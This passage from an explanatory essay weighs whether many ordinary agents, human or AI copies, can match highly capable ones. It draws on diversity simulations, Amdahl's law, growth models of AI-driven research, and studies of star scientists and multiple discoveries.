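Thompson also repeated the simulation and found that groups with the highest possible diversity score did worse than typical random groups. She concluded that randomness, not diversity, had helped. Grim and colleagues disagree, because Hong and Page's diversity score ignores how many different step lengths a group's members have between them. Groups chosen to cover as many step lengths as possible did significantly better than random ones.

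But the result depends on the type of problem. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points similar in height, agents who did well on one landscape also tended to do well on others, as real experts do. The group of best performers then won by a small margin. Random groups regained the lead when agents could use a wider range of step lengths. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models don't reliably show when. Tests on people have also had mixed results. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, Krause and colleagues confirmed the prediction when people estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people tackled a statistical problem.

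Even where the result holds, it supports the case for ordinary agents only modestly. The groups in the simulation are the same size, and the random one wins by about 2 percent. The best performers are also not very exceptional. As Thompson points out, no group could beat an agent that checked all 2,000 points, because it would find the highest one every time.

### Why copies of an AI might work together better than people

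Yudkowsky, as described in the previous section, argues that humans dominate chimpanzees because of better brains. Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* (2020) instead argues that no single human was intelligent enough to take over the world, and that millions did it together by building up a shared culture over many generations. Ngo expects something similar from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. Even a developer who trained only one such system would have strong incentives to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learned.

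Copies of an AI have several advantages over human colleagues. Trammell notes that they can start with identical knowledge and exchange code and experimental records without years of education. A newly hired researcher has to learn how a company does things, but a new copy can begin with everything an experienced copy remembers. Genewein and colleagues write that identical copies can also share the changes that training makes to a model's internal settings, so one copy's experience directly improves the others. They estimate that an organisation could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking computing power from other work.

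A human chief executive can talk to only a few people a day, so big companies need layers of managers. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could communicate fast enough to talk to every employee. In Becker and Murphy's terms, this would lower coordination costs and raise the best size of a team.

If hardware and efficiency kept improving and spending kept growing at the rates of the past decade, then in ten years the world could run about 10 billion AI instances for each one it can run today. Genewein and colleagues say that more instances don't make an individual model more intelligent, but they find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running much faster than today's, would fall short of superintelligence as a group. By their standard, a superintelligent group would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts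 working on one problem for ten years.

Ngo thinks groups are also easier to improve, because changing the rules by which people or AIs cooperate is much easier than redesigning a brain. But he concedes that the parts of a brain are far more tightly integrated than the members of a team, so a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. Nobody has tested this, but if it is right, copies that only exchange messages will lose to a single larger model even when their messages are very fast.

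Genewein and colleagues describe several other obstacles. Larger groups eventually face growing communication overhead, and agents may persuade each other of falsehoods that spread through the group. New scientific theories also need physical experiments, which take time no matter how many researchers are waiting for the results.

AI systems trained on human writing may also be unable to form genuinely new concepts, an obstacle the report calls the abstraction barrier. For example, a model trained only on texts from before Newton would probably never work out general relativity. The report suggests that large groups of systems might still reach superintelligence even if no single system overcomes this barrier. That is plausible for work that uses existing concepts, but it is less clear how a million copies would find a concept that none of them can form. Human societies did develop such concepts,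 though it took millennia of observing the world and testing ideas against it.

### A hundred Einsteins

Copies that share knowledge easily can also become less useful to each other. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system in which several AI workers investigate different hypotheses in parallel. Each worker reads the shared memory and the other workers' conclusions at the start of every cycle, then publishes its own conclusions at the end. This should reduce duplication, but it could also lead all the workers to the same mistake. The system can periodically clear the accumulated memory, except for the best program found so far, so that old material doesn't bias the next round.

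Human scientists have had the same problem. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, give the example of stomach ulcers, which some researchers blamed on acid and others on bacteria. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and most researchers dropped the idea. A few kept working on it, and in 1984 Marshall and Warren published decisive evidence for it. If all the researchers had shared the same assumptions and read the same study, they might have abandoned the correct explanation.

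Trammell applies this worry to AI copies. Even if every instance of Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, were as smart as Einstein, they would all have similar biases. Einstein resisted ideas that Bohr was willing to pursue, so in Trammell's view the two may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Suppose Einstein's way of thinking has a 60 percent chance of suiting a problem and Bohr's has an independent 40 percent chance. A hundred Einsteins would still succeed only 60 percent of the time, while Einstein and Bohr together would succeed 76 percent of the time.

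Telling copies of a model to play different roles may not make them diverse enough. Singer and Garzino Demo accept that such instructions add some variety, but argue that a model asked to criticise its own work will generally miss whatever its training left out. They recommend combining models with different designs and training data, and expect such groups to avoid the personal friction that disagreement causes among people. They overstate the evidence when they cite Hong and Page as proof that diverse groups should outperform experts on hard problems. Singer also co-wrote the 2019 replication, which warned against reading the result so broadly.

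Trammell expects the problem to shrink, because developers can alter an artificial neural network far more easily than a human brain. With enough investment, an AI team could eventually become more diverse than a human team of the same size. That would reduce the advantage of using copies, since one training run can supply any number of identical agents, but each kind of agent that really thinks differently needs extra training.

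## The view that steps which must happen in order limit both

A task's serial depth is the number of its steps that must happen one after another, however many agents are available. If most of a project's time goes on such steps, extra agents may add little, and so may more capable ones. For example, to find out whether a new drug keeps patients alive for five years, a hundred Einsteins would have to give patients the drug and wait, and so would one mind far beyond Einstein's.

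Consider a project that would take one researcher 100 days. Sixty days are spent on work that colleagues could share, such as reading papers and labelling data. Another 30 are spent on reasoning in which each thought depends on the one before, and the last ten on waiting for experiments to run. Adding ordinary colleagues could cut the project to 40 days at best, because they can't shorten the reasoning or the waiting. An agent that thought infinitely fast would still have to wait ten days for the experiments, and adding more such agents wouldn't shorten the wait.

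### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl worked out the arithmetic for numbers in 1967, for computers with several processors. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies the same formula to AI agents. If s is the share of the work that nobody can divide, and N is the number of agents, then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

With s = 0.1, ten agents finish 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred agents 9.2 times and a thousand about 9.9 times. The speedup stays below 10 however many agents are added, because the tenth of the work that can't be divided still takes the same time.

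The returns to parallel effort, λ, therefore shrink as the group grows. In this example λ is about 0.47 at ten agents, 0.08 at a hundred and 0.009 at a thousand, so assuming that λ stays at the value measured in small teams would badly overstate what a large team could do. An agent that worked twenty times as fast at every step would beat any number of ordinary agents. Amdahl's law alone therefore favors capability over numbers, and it limits the returns to capability only where better agents can't shorten the serial steps.

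John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people who get more processors usually take on larger problems. Suppose a group keeps the time fixed and adds divisible work. If s is now the share of its time spent on serial steps, the group does s + (1 − s)N times as much work as one agent could. With s = 0.1, a thousand agents do about 900 times as much. *Scalable problems and memory bounded speedup* (Sun and Ni, 1992) calls the two measures fixed-size and fixed-time speedup, and adds a third for when a computer's memory limits the size of the problem.

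The two formulas are consistent, but they suit different goals. A weather service with a thousand times the processors can forecast in much finer detail by the same deadline. A drug company with a thousand times the staff can test many more drugs, but it won't learn any sooner whether a particular one works. Liang concludes that extra agents help people exploit existing knowledge, not explore the frontier. That seems too strong, because a company that tests a thousand drugs at once is more likely to find a good one than one that tests ten.

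### Trammell's ceiling on usable effort

Trammell builds a limit of this kind into a model of economic growth in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026). The main example is a robot factory whose owner wants to make robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody has to develop it first.

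Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and says that the effort a project can use is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for dividing and recombining their work. If a company has a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 10,000 of them, hiring another million adds nothing. Better tools raise this limit. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, but that automation could increase their number so quickly that the limit on coordination starts to matter more.

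This changes a standard argument about the software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software on a fixed stock of hardware. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. In the usual models, progress accelerates if algorithms have historically improved faster than research effort on them has grown. Trammell agrees that an explosion requires this condition but argues that it isn't enough.

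As a simplified example, suppose that each doubling of algorithm quality doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run but makes the next doubling 1.5 times as hard. Suppose also that progress is proportional to the number of researchers the company can actually use, and that the first doubling takes a year.

| Growth in usable researchers with each doubling | Months taken by the first four doublings |
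|---|---|
| 2 times | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| 1.7 times | 12, 10.6, 9.3, 8.2 |
| 1.5 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |

The rows correspond to Trammell's three cases. If parallelization technology keeps up with the number of researchers, the usual conclusion holds. If it grows more slowly than the number of researchers but still outpaces the growing difficulty of research, progress accelerates more slowly. If it only keeps pace with the difficulty, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth does not keep accelerating. Nobody knows which row is closest to reality, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question.

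Trammell gives two reasons why AI research can't be fully parallel. One is the serial depth of experiments, meaning that training a model involves long chains of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes faster chips or other technical advances. A company also can't skip the process by trying every possible model. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion internal settings could only be 0 or 1, a device that stored all the combinations would be so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

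The other reason is coordination. A million AI researchers have to choose different plans, learn from each other's results and combine their findings. Identical copies can do this more easily than people, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together when machines take over research. After the jump, a company can still use only a finite number of them.

The coordination limit applies to headcount, not capability. Trammell accepts that AI systems could also speed up research by developing better "research taste", or judgement about which experiments to run. Trammell also accepts that, unlike human researchers, they presumably won't leave to found competitors.

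Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress at the research group Forethought, argued in earlier comments that low returns to parallel effort make an explosion slightly more likely, which complicates the pessimistic reading. In the past, AI companies increased their research effort largely by hiring. If λ is low, hiring added little useful effort, so useful effort must be very productive to have yielded the progress that followed. AIs doing research can supply more of it by thinking faster, which avoids the losses from working in parallel. Davidson's central guess, which he admits rests on thin evidence, is λ = 0.4. At that value, ten times as many researchers provide only 2.5 times the useful effort, whereas researchers who think ten times as fast could provide ten times as much.

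That works only while thinking is the slow step. Davidson also remarks that workers who thought ten billion times faster would depend entirely on computing power, so extra labour would be useless. How soon computing power becomes the limit is disputed. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses one formula that caps the gain from unlimited superintelligent labour at about thirtyfold.

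### A test with NanoGPT

Trammell proposes to measure the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for the same length of time. Researchers could then see the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. A suitable problem is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, training time on eight advanced chips fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 2 minutes 20 seconds in 2025.

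As a contest goes on, extra people may duplicate work, and the remaining improvements get harder to find. Both reduce returns, so it matters that the period is kept fixed. In a study of the speedrun from July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. This is the closest existing measurement to the one Trammell wants, but it measures the cost of progress, and a hundred people working for a day could cost as much as one person working for a hundred days and achieve much less.

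Trammell also suggests checking which past improvements depended on others. Suppose two changes each cut training time by 10 percent, and together cut it by 19 percent. They work independently, so two teams could have found them at the same time. If the second helps only once the first is in place, someone probably had to find them in order. An April study by METR (2026) sorted the speedrun's records by the depth and origin of the idea, from a new training method invented during the contest to an upgrade of a standard software library. Anyone can try a library upgrade, whatever the other contestants are doing. But the best value of a setting often depends on the rest of the program, so somebody may have to adjust it again after every change.

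The proposed experiment would be a better test of coordination than of the delay caused by experiments that must run one after another. At 2 minutes 20 seconds per run, an agent can make about 200 attempts in a row in a working day, but a company whose full training runs take three months can make only four in a year. A thousand agents that did well on the speedrun could still spend most of their time waiting in research that needs the largest runs.

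### Jones and the marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2024 that people should talk about the "marginal returns to intelligence": how much being smarter helps with a task, and what other factors hold progress back once intelligence is abundant. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns the phrase into an economic quantity. Jones treats research as a set of tasks, some for people and some for machines, and combines the output of each task, r(j), into a rate of progress proportional to

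[∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ), with θ below zero

The lower θ is, the more the weakest tasks limit the average. At θ = −1 the formula is a harmonic mean, the same average that Amdahl's law uses for the parts of a computer. If two equally important tasks both run at a rate of 1 and one becomes infinitely fast, the average rises only from 1 to 2.

For small improvements, the marginal return to machine intelligence equals the share of research spending on machines and other non-labour inputs, which is about a third in rich countries. Making machines 1 percent better therefore speeds up progress by about a third of a percent. This elasticity resembles κ in the earlier model, but it falls as the machines improve. At θ = −1, progress is 1.7 times as fast with machines ten times as productive, 2.0 times as fast with machines a hundred times as productive, and only 2.25 times as fast with infinitely productive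 machines.

The limit of 2.25 is the product of two speedups of 1.5. If machine tasks account for a third of the total and become instant, Amdahl's law gives the first speedup. Those tasks also become free, so the laboratory can spend 1.5 times as much on the remaining tasks, which speeds them up by the same factor. This second gain assumes that money can speed up the remaining tasks. Extra researchers can run more interviews, but extra spending can't make mice age faster, and for steps of that kind Jones's limit is too high. It is also too high where much of the equipment isn't AI. If AI accounts for only half of the non-labour tasks, and telescopes, buildings and materials for the rest, infinite intelligence speeds up progress by a factor of 1.44.

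The caps rise quickly once AI takes over work that people do now:

| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speedup, at θ = −1 |
|---|---|
| none | 2.25 |
| 25 percent | 4 |
| 50 percent | 9 |
| 90 percent | 225 |

Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does any of them. Amodei has described a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI systems working in parallel. If more than half of human research tasks couldn't be done on a computer, these systems would speed up research less than tenfold. In pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, the gain could be very large. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem worked in such a field.

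The evidence for θ = −1 is suggestive at best. Jones relies on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, in which the median estimate was about −1. But that study looked at how the contributions of human team members combine, and AI's contributions may combine with people's differently. Jones also notes that a computer takes a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of the economy hasn't improved nearly as much.

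Even modest gains would matter. If AI raised yearly productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent, living standards would be about 50 times higher after 150 years. But the same problem recurs across the whole economy, where slowly improving industries hold back faster ones.

Tadepalli reaches a related result with a model of growth, in which a lasting explosion requires both better agents and more of them. If AI researchers multiply but the range of tasks they can do stays fixed, the tasks left to humans eventually limit growth, even with unlimited computing. If the range widens but the number of AI researchers stays fixed, exponential growth can't continue either, because research keeps getting harder without more researchers to offset it.

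In Liang's "novelty bottleneck" model, the limit is human judgement. Some share of the decisions in a task are new to the AI, so people have to make them, as well as check results and fix mistakes. If a tenth of the decisions are new and each decision takes a person equally long, human work falls at most tenfold, however fast the AI makes the rest. Better agents reduce the human work per decision, but a task twice as large still needs twice as much human work. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality follows almost directly from the assumptions. It would not hold if AI systems learned enough during a task to need less and less help. Several people can also share the new decisions, so they don't always have to be made one after another. In Liang's model, a team with AI agents finishes a task four times as large in twice the time.

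### Which steps capability can remove

All these models start with a list of steps and estimate how fast agents can get through it. A more capable agent might find a shorter list. An experienced mechanic may locate a fault with two tests where a novice needs ten, even if both work at the same speed. Greater capability can remove many of the steps when they consist of reasoning, dead ends and experiments that a better theory would have made unnecessary.

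A large group can also shorten a chain of experiments, but the number of experiments it must run rises steeply with each round saved. Suppose each experiment has ten possible results, and the result determines which experiment should come next. The group can save one round of waiting by running the first experiment and all ten possible follow-ups at once. Saving two rounds takes 111 simultaneous experiments, and saving ten takes about 11 billion. If a more capable agent can rule out all but two of the results in advance each time, saving ten rounds takes only 2,047. Better judgement therefore makes a large group far more useful, provided that the experiments don't require results or materials that nobody has yet.

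Better tools can also replace slow steps with faster ones. A simulator may spare engineers most of their physical tests, and faster chips shorten every training run. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* describes how such gains could reinforce each other, since research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. Capable agents would presumably develop these tools sooner, but they would still need real measurements to check a simulator's accuracy, and time to build chip factories.

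Other delays come from institutions. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists ethics and biosafety approvals, legal agreements to share data, visas, peer review and the years it takes to train a scientist. AI could remove some of these directly, because a company can copy a trained model much faster than a person can be educated. But even if an agent fills in an application perfectly, the committee that reviews it may still meet once a month. Only the people who run the institution can change that, and they may have good reasons not to, since some of the delays protect patients and the public.

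Capability helps least with processes that take a fixed time. If a company would otherwise test ten drugs one after another, with five years for each, an agent that picked the right drug first would save 45 years, but the remaining trial would still take five. The company could stop that trial earlier if some early sign reliably predicted survival, but someone must first have followed enough patients for long enough to know that it does. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to recognise when a crash programme could build human-level AI, similarly argues that if the AI needs lengthy training in the physical world, that training sets a minimum length for the project, whatever its budget.

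Progress can still be very fast when each step has a minimum length, if the work repeats. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers how long each round of AI self-improvement takes. Growth speeds up while the rounds get shorter, then settles into a steady exponential at machine speed once they can't shrink any further. Suppose the first round takes a year and each later one is 10 percent shorter. Without a minimum, infinitely many rounds would fit into ten years. With a minimum of one month, the rounds stop shrinking after about nine years, and the developer then completes twelve a year. If each round doubled the AI's capability, those twelve rounds would multiply it by 4,096.

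## Evidence from science: whether average researchers can replace outstanding ones

Ten fruit pickers who each fill one basket a day can replace one who fills ten. Scientists' output is also very unequal, but that alone doesn't make the best of them irreplaceable. Showing that an outstanding scientist is irreplaceable would require removing the scientist, giving the same money to average colleagues and finding that they never produce comparable results. The colleagues might also be partial substitutes, making the same discovery twenty years later or needing five times the staff to make it just as soon.

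Nobody has run an experiment to test whether average researchers can replace outstanding ones. The closest evidence comes from studies of what happened after leading scientists died, and from lists of discoveries that several people made independently.

### How unequal output is

Alfred Lotka, a mathematician and chemist, counted scientists' publications in 1926 and found a simple pattern. Lotka's law, as the blog Nintil describes it, holds that the number of authors falls with the square of the number of papers they publish, though the exact exponent varies by discipline. For every 10,000 authors with one paper, there are 2,500 with two, 100 with ten and one with a hundred. If nobody publishes more than 100 papers, the totals are as follows:

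| Papers per author | Share of authors | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 19% |
| 2 to 9 | 33% | 35% |
| 10 to 100 | 6% | 45% |

Under Lotka's law, raising the maximum number of papers per author from 100 to 1,000 would raise the share of papers by authors with at least ten from 45 to 62 percent. But if all papers are equally good, a hundred authors with one paper each contribute as much as one author with 100, so the law is compatible with prolific authors being perfectly replaceable.

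The most cited papers are even more concentrated among a few scientists than papers overall. Nintil cites a study of 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011. Only 1 percent of them published every year, but that group wrote or co-wrote about 40 percent of all papers and 87 percent of those with more than 1,000 citations.

Many of these people run laboratories. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) describes a convention in the life sciences that the junior researcher who did the work is listed as first author and the head of the laboratory as last. A head with ten junior researchers who each write two papers a year can publish 20 a year without doing any of the experiments. Counts of papers per author therefore partly measure how many people an author employs, so they are a poor guide to what one very capable person can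 do.

The management scholars Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis argued in 2012 that performance is similarly unequal in many other occupations. They examined 198 samples covering more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. A heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme results are fairly common, fit about 94 percent of the samples better than a bell curve did.

James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett replied in 2014 that much of this inequality came from the choice of measures. Some samples counted rare achievements such as award nominations, on which good and terrible actors usually both score zero. Beck and colleagues found that performance looks closer to a bell curve when the measure covers the whole job and everyone has similar opportunities.

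The best-known figure about programmers is even less reliable. In 1968 Harold Sackman and colleagues published an experiment in which one experienced programmer took 28 times as long as another to debug the same program. The experiment included only 12 such programmers, and the ratio compares the slowest with the fastest, so one unusually slow performance could produce it. The programmers also worked under different conditions, and some used a more convenient programming language. Lutz Prechelt, a computer scientist, reanalysed the data in 1999 along with many later experiments and found that the slowest quarter of programmers usually took only a few times as long as the fastest quarter. Even a reliable ratio would leave out the programs that only the best programmers can write.

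### Fame, money and luck

Luck makes equally able people look unequal. Suppose 10,000 identical scientists each try ten projects, and each project has a 10 percent chance of success. About 3,500 will have no successes, and about 16 will have five or more. This kind of luck is too weak to explain Lotka's law by itself, but early success also brings grants, students and attention, which make later success more likely.

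Famous scientists can also receive more credit than their contributions deserve, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. *How Citation Boosts Promote Scientific Paradigm Shifts and Nobel Prizes* notes that this disadvantages younger or less known scholars. A scientist choosing between two equally useful papers to cite may pick the one by the famous author.

Citations can become more concentrated without any change in who does the best work. *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) describes Nielsen and Andersen's analysis of 4 million authors, which found that the most cited 1 percent raised their share of citations from 14 to 21 percent between 2000 and 2015. Neither these authors' productivity nor the impact of each of their papers increased over that period. The productivity measure divides credit for each paper among its authors, so someone who goes from writing five papers alone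 to writing ten with a partner is equally productive by this measure, but can collect citations from twice as many papers.

Some evidence suggests that fame isn't the whole explanation. In 1961, future winners of the Nobel Prize in physics received 62 citations on average, compared with 42 for recent winners and 5.5 for other scientists, so the prize itself evidently didn't create most of the attention. But the future winners may already have been famous among physicists, and we can't tell from citation counts what would have happened without these scientists.

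### What coauthors lose when a star dies

Because a leading scientist's sudden death is unrelated to how well colleagues' work was going, researchers can compare the colleagues' output before and after it. This avoids the problem that stars choose good collaborators.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent American life scientists, or "stars", who died suddenly at 67 or younger. They compared the coauthor in each of 5,267 star-coauthor pairs with a similar scientist whose star collaborator had not died. Coauthors' output, measured in papers with more weight given to those in frequently cited journals, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The average star had 47 such coauthors, so their combined loss roughly equaled the output of two to four typical coauthors.

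The loss took three or four years to become clear, perhaps because the coauthors were still using the star's last ideas and grants. Close collaborators published somewhat more without the star, but not enough to make up for the joint papers they could no longer write.

Azoulay and his colleagues found more evidence that stars helped their coauthors by supplying ideas than by getting them money and favours. Coauthors whose research topics overlapped most with the star's lost 12 percent of their output. Coauthors of highly cited stars lost more than others, but coauthors of especially well-funded stars did not. Whether the star had recently sat on the panels that award government grants also made no clear difference. Azoulay and his colleagues could not rule out that stars had influenced journal editors on their coauthors' behalf.

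Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, examined a newer set of 63 deaths and 9,263 pairs of scientists. They used the journals in which each scientist had published to measure the distance between the pair's fields. Only coauthors in closely related fields produced significantly less high-quality work after the death. The total number of papers also fell for coauthors in distant fields, who had presumably relied on the deceased scientist for skills they lacked. Coauthors at a middle distance lost the least.

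Surprisingly, the coauthors who worked on nearly the same subjects as the star lost the most quality. They already had much of the star's knowledge, so they should have been best placed to continue alone. Their losses suggest that the star had judgement or unwritten knowledge that they hadn't picked up, even after working together. But a loss of 5 to 12 percent means the coauthors kept most of their productivity.

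### What happens to the star's field

After a star scientist's death, the field could suffer more than the star's coauthors did, or other scientists could fill the gap. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 elite life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used a National Library of Medicine algorithm to find papers on the same subjects as each star's recent work. These papers formed 3,076 small fields, which they compared with 31,142 similar fields whose stars had lived.

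| Papers in the dead stars' fields | Change relative to similar fields |
|---|---|
| by the star's former collaborators | −20.7% |
| by other scientists | +8.6% |
| by other scientists, and among the 1 percent most cited | about +38% |
| by both groups together | +5.2%, not clearly different from zero |

Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers before the death, so a modest increase by everyone else could outweigh the collaborators' decline. The new work came mostly from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the field. They worked on its main questions but usually brought newer ideas and did not cite the star.

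Few of the 452 stars could have kept these outsiders out directly, since only three had sat on a grant panel in their last five years and only three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders did not want to challenge a famous expert, because more of them arrived when the star had been especially eminent. They also found more newcomers in fields where the star's close collaborators had less control over funding and publication.

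This is the best evidence that science can do without any particular star, but it is weaker than it looks. The table leaves out papers the stars wrote themselves, so it doesn't show that the newcomers replaced the stars' own work. The newcomers' total output also didn't rise. They wrote more about the dead star's subject and less about something else, so at least part of the recovery came from work shifted away from other fields. And the people who replaced the star may have been exceptional too, given how many of their papers were among the most cited, in which case the recovery tells us little about whether average scientists could have done it.

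In Lab Manager's *New Science Blooms after Star Researchers Die, Study Finds*, Azoulay concludes that stars may "overstay their welcome" at the top of their fields, not that they are bad. The results support this only in part, because although newcomers published most in fields where the star's work had been losing momentum, the effect came mainly from stars who died relatively young and was small for older ones. Azoulay and colleagues warn that a star's last years may not reflect a lifetime's contribution, and that the effect may differ in fields such as pure mathematics or particle physics.

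### Strong and weak members of a team

If one outstanding scientist were enough to make a team succeed, a team's success would depend mainly on its best member. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, tested this with 24 million research articles and 3.9 million US patents. They scored each person by how many citations their work tends to receive, after accounting for coauthors, and then looked for the kind of average of these scores that best predicted a team's result.

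The best prediction was close to the harmonic mean, which depends most on the lowest scores. For two people with scores a and b, it is

2 / (1/a + 1/b)

If a team's two members have scores of 10 and 2, the harmonic mean is 3.3, which is much closer to the weaker member's score than the ordinary average of 6 is. Doubling the stronger score to 20 raises the harmonic mean only to 3.6, while doubling the weaker one to 4 raises it to 5.7.

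This resembles Kremer's O-ring model, and Jones took the value θ = −1 for research in general from this study. The result seems to favour improving a team's weakest members over hiring geniuses, but it also counts against replacing a genius with a crowd. The harmonic mean of many scores of 2 is still 2, so apart from the general advantage that teams have over people working alone, adding members of the same quality doesn't raise a paper's predicted impact, though a crowd could write more papers.

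The pattern has other possible causes. An eminent professor may contribute little to a student's minor project and still appear as an author. The paper's few citations then reflect the student's work, not what happens when both work equally hard. People also tend to team up with others who have similar scores, so very unequal teams are unusual and may have formed for unusual reasons.

### Whether great scientists need the ordinary ones

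The philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science owed much of its progress to "the work of men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre" (quoted in translation in The Spectator, 1972). This view, now known as the Ortega hypothesis, holds that great discoveries rest on a mass of small contributions. The rival Newton hypothesis, named after Isaac Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, holds that leading scientists build mainly on the work of other leading scientists.

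*The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), by the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole, tested Ortega's idea on physicists. The Coles took the most cited paper by each of 84 physicists and looked at whose work it cited. About 60 percent of the citations went to researchers at nine top departments, which employed 21 percent of physicists. On average, physicists at those departments received about 5.6 times as many of these citations as physicists elsewhere. Less important papers also cited the elite heavily. The Coles tentatively concluded that science might advance just as fast with far fewer scientists.

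The remaining 40 percent of citations went to physicists outside those departments, and an important paper might have been impossible without the work of one of them. The Coles replied that ordinary scientists are easier to replace. It would be hard to replace the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, but many people could have done the work of someone he cited once.

Nintil illustrates the argument with three top researchers who each cite ten papers, all 30 by different ordinary scientists. If there are 100 ordinary scientists, 70 go uncited. An employer doesn't know in advance who will be useful, and dismissing 70 people at random would remove, on average, 21 of the 30 whose work the top researchers needed. The Coles' conclusion that science could manage with fewer scientists holds only if employers can identify the right people beforehand or the nine remaining from those 30 can do the missing work.

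Two other critics, MacRoberts and MacRoberts, argued that reference lists are incomplete. If a paper draws on ten earlier ones, later authors may cite only that paper, not the ten. Nintil doubts that this would change the result, because scientists also use famous work without citing it. For example, most papers that mention PCR, the standard method of copying DNA, don't cite the people who developed it.

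A much larger test also supports the Newton hypothesis. *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, 2010) examined nearly 870,000 papers published in 2003. In every broad field, the most cited papers were more likely than others to cite earlier papers that were highly cited. The difference was large in the life and health sciences and much smaller in the physical and social sciences. The pattern persisted among references to papers from 2002 alone, whose later citation counts researchers could hardly have foreseen.

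However, scientists may also need work that they cite less often. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that many of the references in leading papers are to medium-impact work, and that nobody knows whether the discoveries would have been possible without it.

The strongest evidence against shrinking science came from one of the Coles, in a 1985 study with Meyer. They looked at American physics departments, which hired more assistant professors and then fewer between 1963 and 1975. If the supply of talented physicists had been small and fixed, the share of new professors whose work others cited should have fallen as hiring grew, but it hardly changed. The number of good physicists seemed to rise and fall with the number hired, so hiring half as many would probably have meant losing about half of the good ones.

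Most of the extra professors still had little influence. Of those who started between 1963 and 1965, 45 percent received no citations over the next 11 years. Universities gained from hiring more professors largely because ability varied and they didn't know in advance who would do well. That is a good reason to train many scientists, but it doesn't apply to running more copies of one AI model.

### Discoveries that more than one person made

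Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They argued that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the knowledge it requires is available. Gregor Mendel's work on heredity fits their argument well. Few biologists noticed it when it appeared in 1866, but three botanists reported the same laws within a few months of each other in 1900. The laws would have been found without Mendel, though perhaps 34 years later.

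The sociologist Robert Merton later examined 264 such cases, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. He concluded that genius still matters, because one genius does the work of a considerable number of other scientists. The physicist Lord Kelvin, for example, made at least 32 of these multiple discoveries, and it took 30 other scientists to make the same ones. This is the closest that historical evidence comes to showing how many ordinary scientists could replace an outstanding one, but a ratio of 30 to 1 would be misleading. The 30 included Hermann von Helmholtz and Henri Poincaré, who were hardly ordinary, and the group made many other discoveries too.

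Most discoveries could have a single discoverer even if many people were capable of making them, so having only one discoverer doesn't show that a discovery needed a genius. The historian Derek de Solla Price illustrated this with 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples. About 368 apples go untouched, 368 have one picker, and 264 have two or more. Of the apples that anyone reaches for, 58 percent have just one picker, even though all the pickers are equally able.

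Lists of multiple discoveries have the opposite weakness. A discovery that only one person could have made would never appear on such a list, so even a long list can't prove that such discoveries are rare. Historians also sometimes treat two ideas as the same when one was much more complete than the other. And as with the stars who died, the second discoverer was often another exceptional scientist. The lists show that many discoveries didn't depend on one person, but they don't show that enough average people could have made them.

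### Agents beyond the human range

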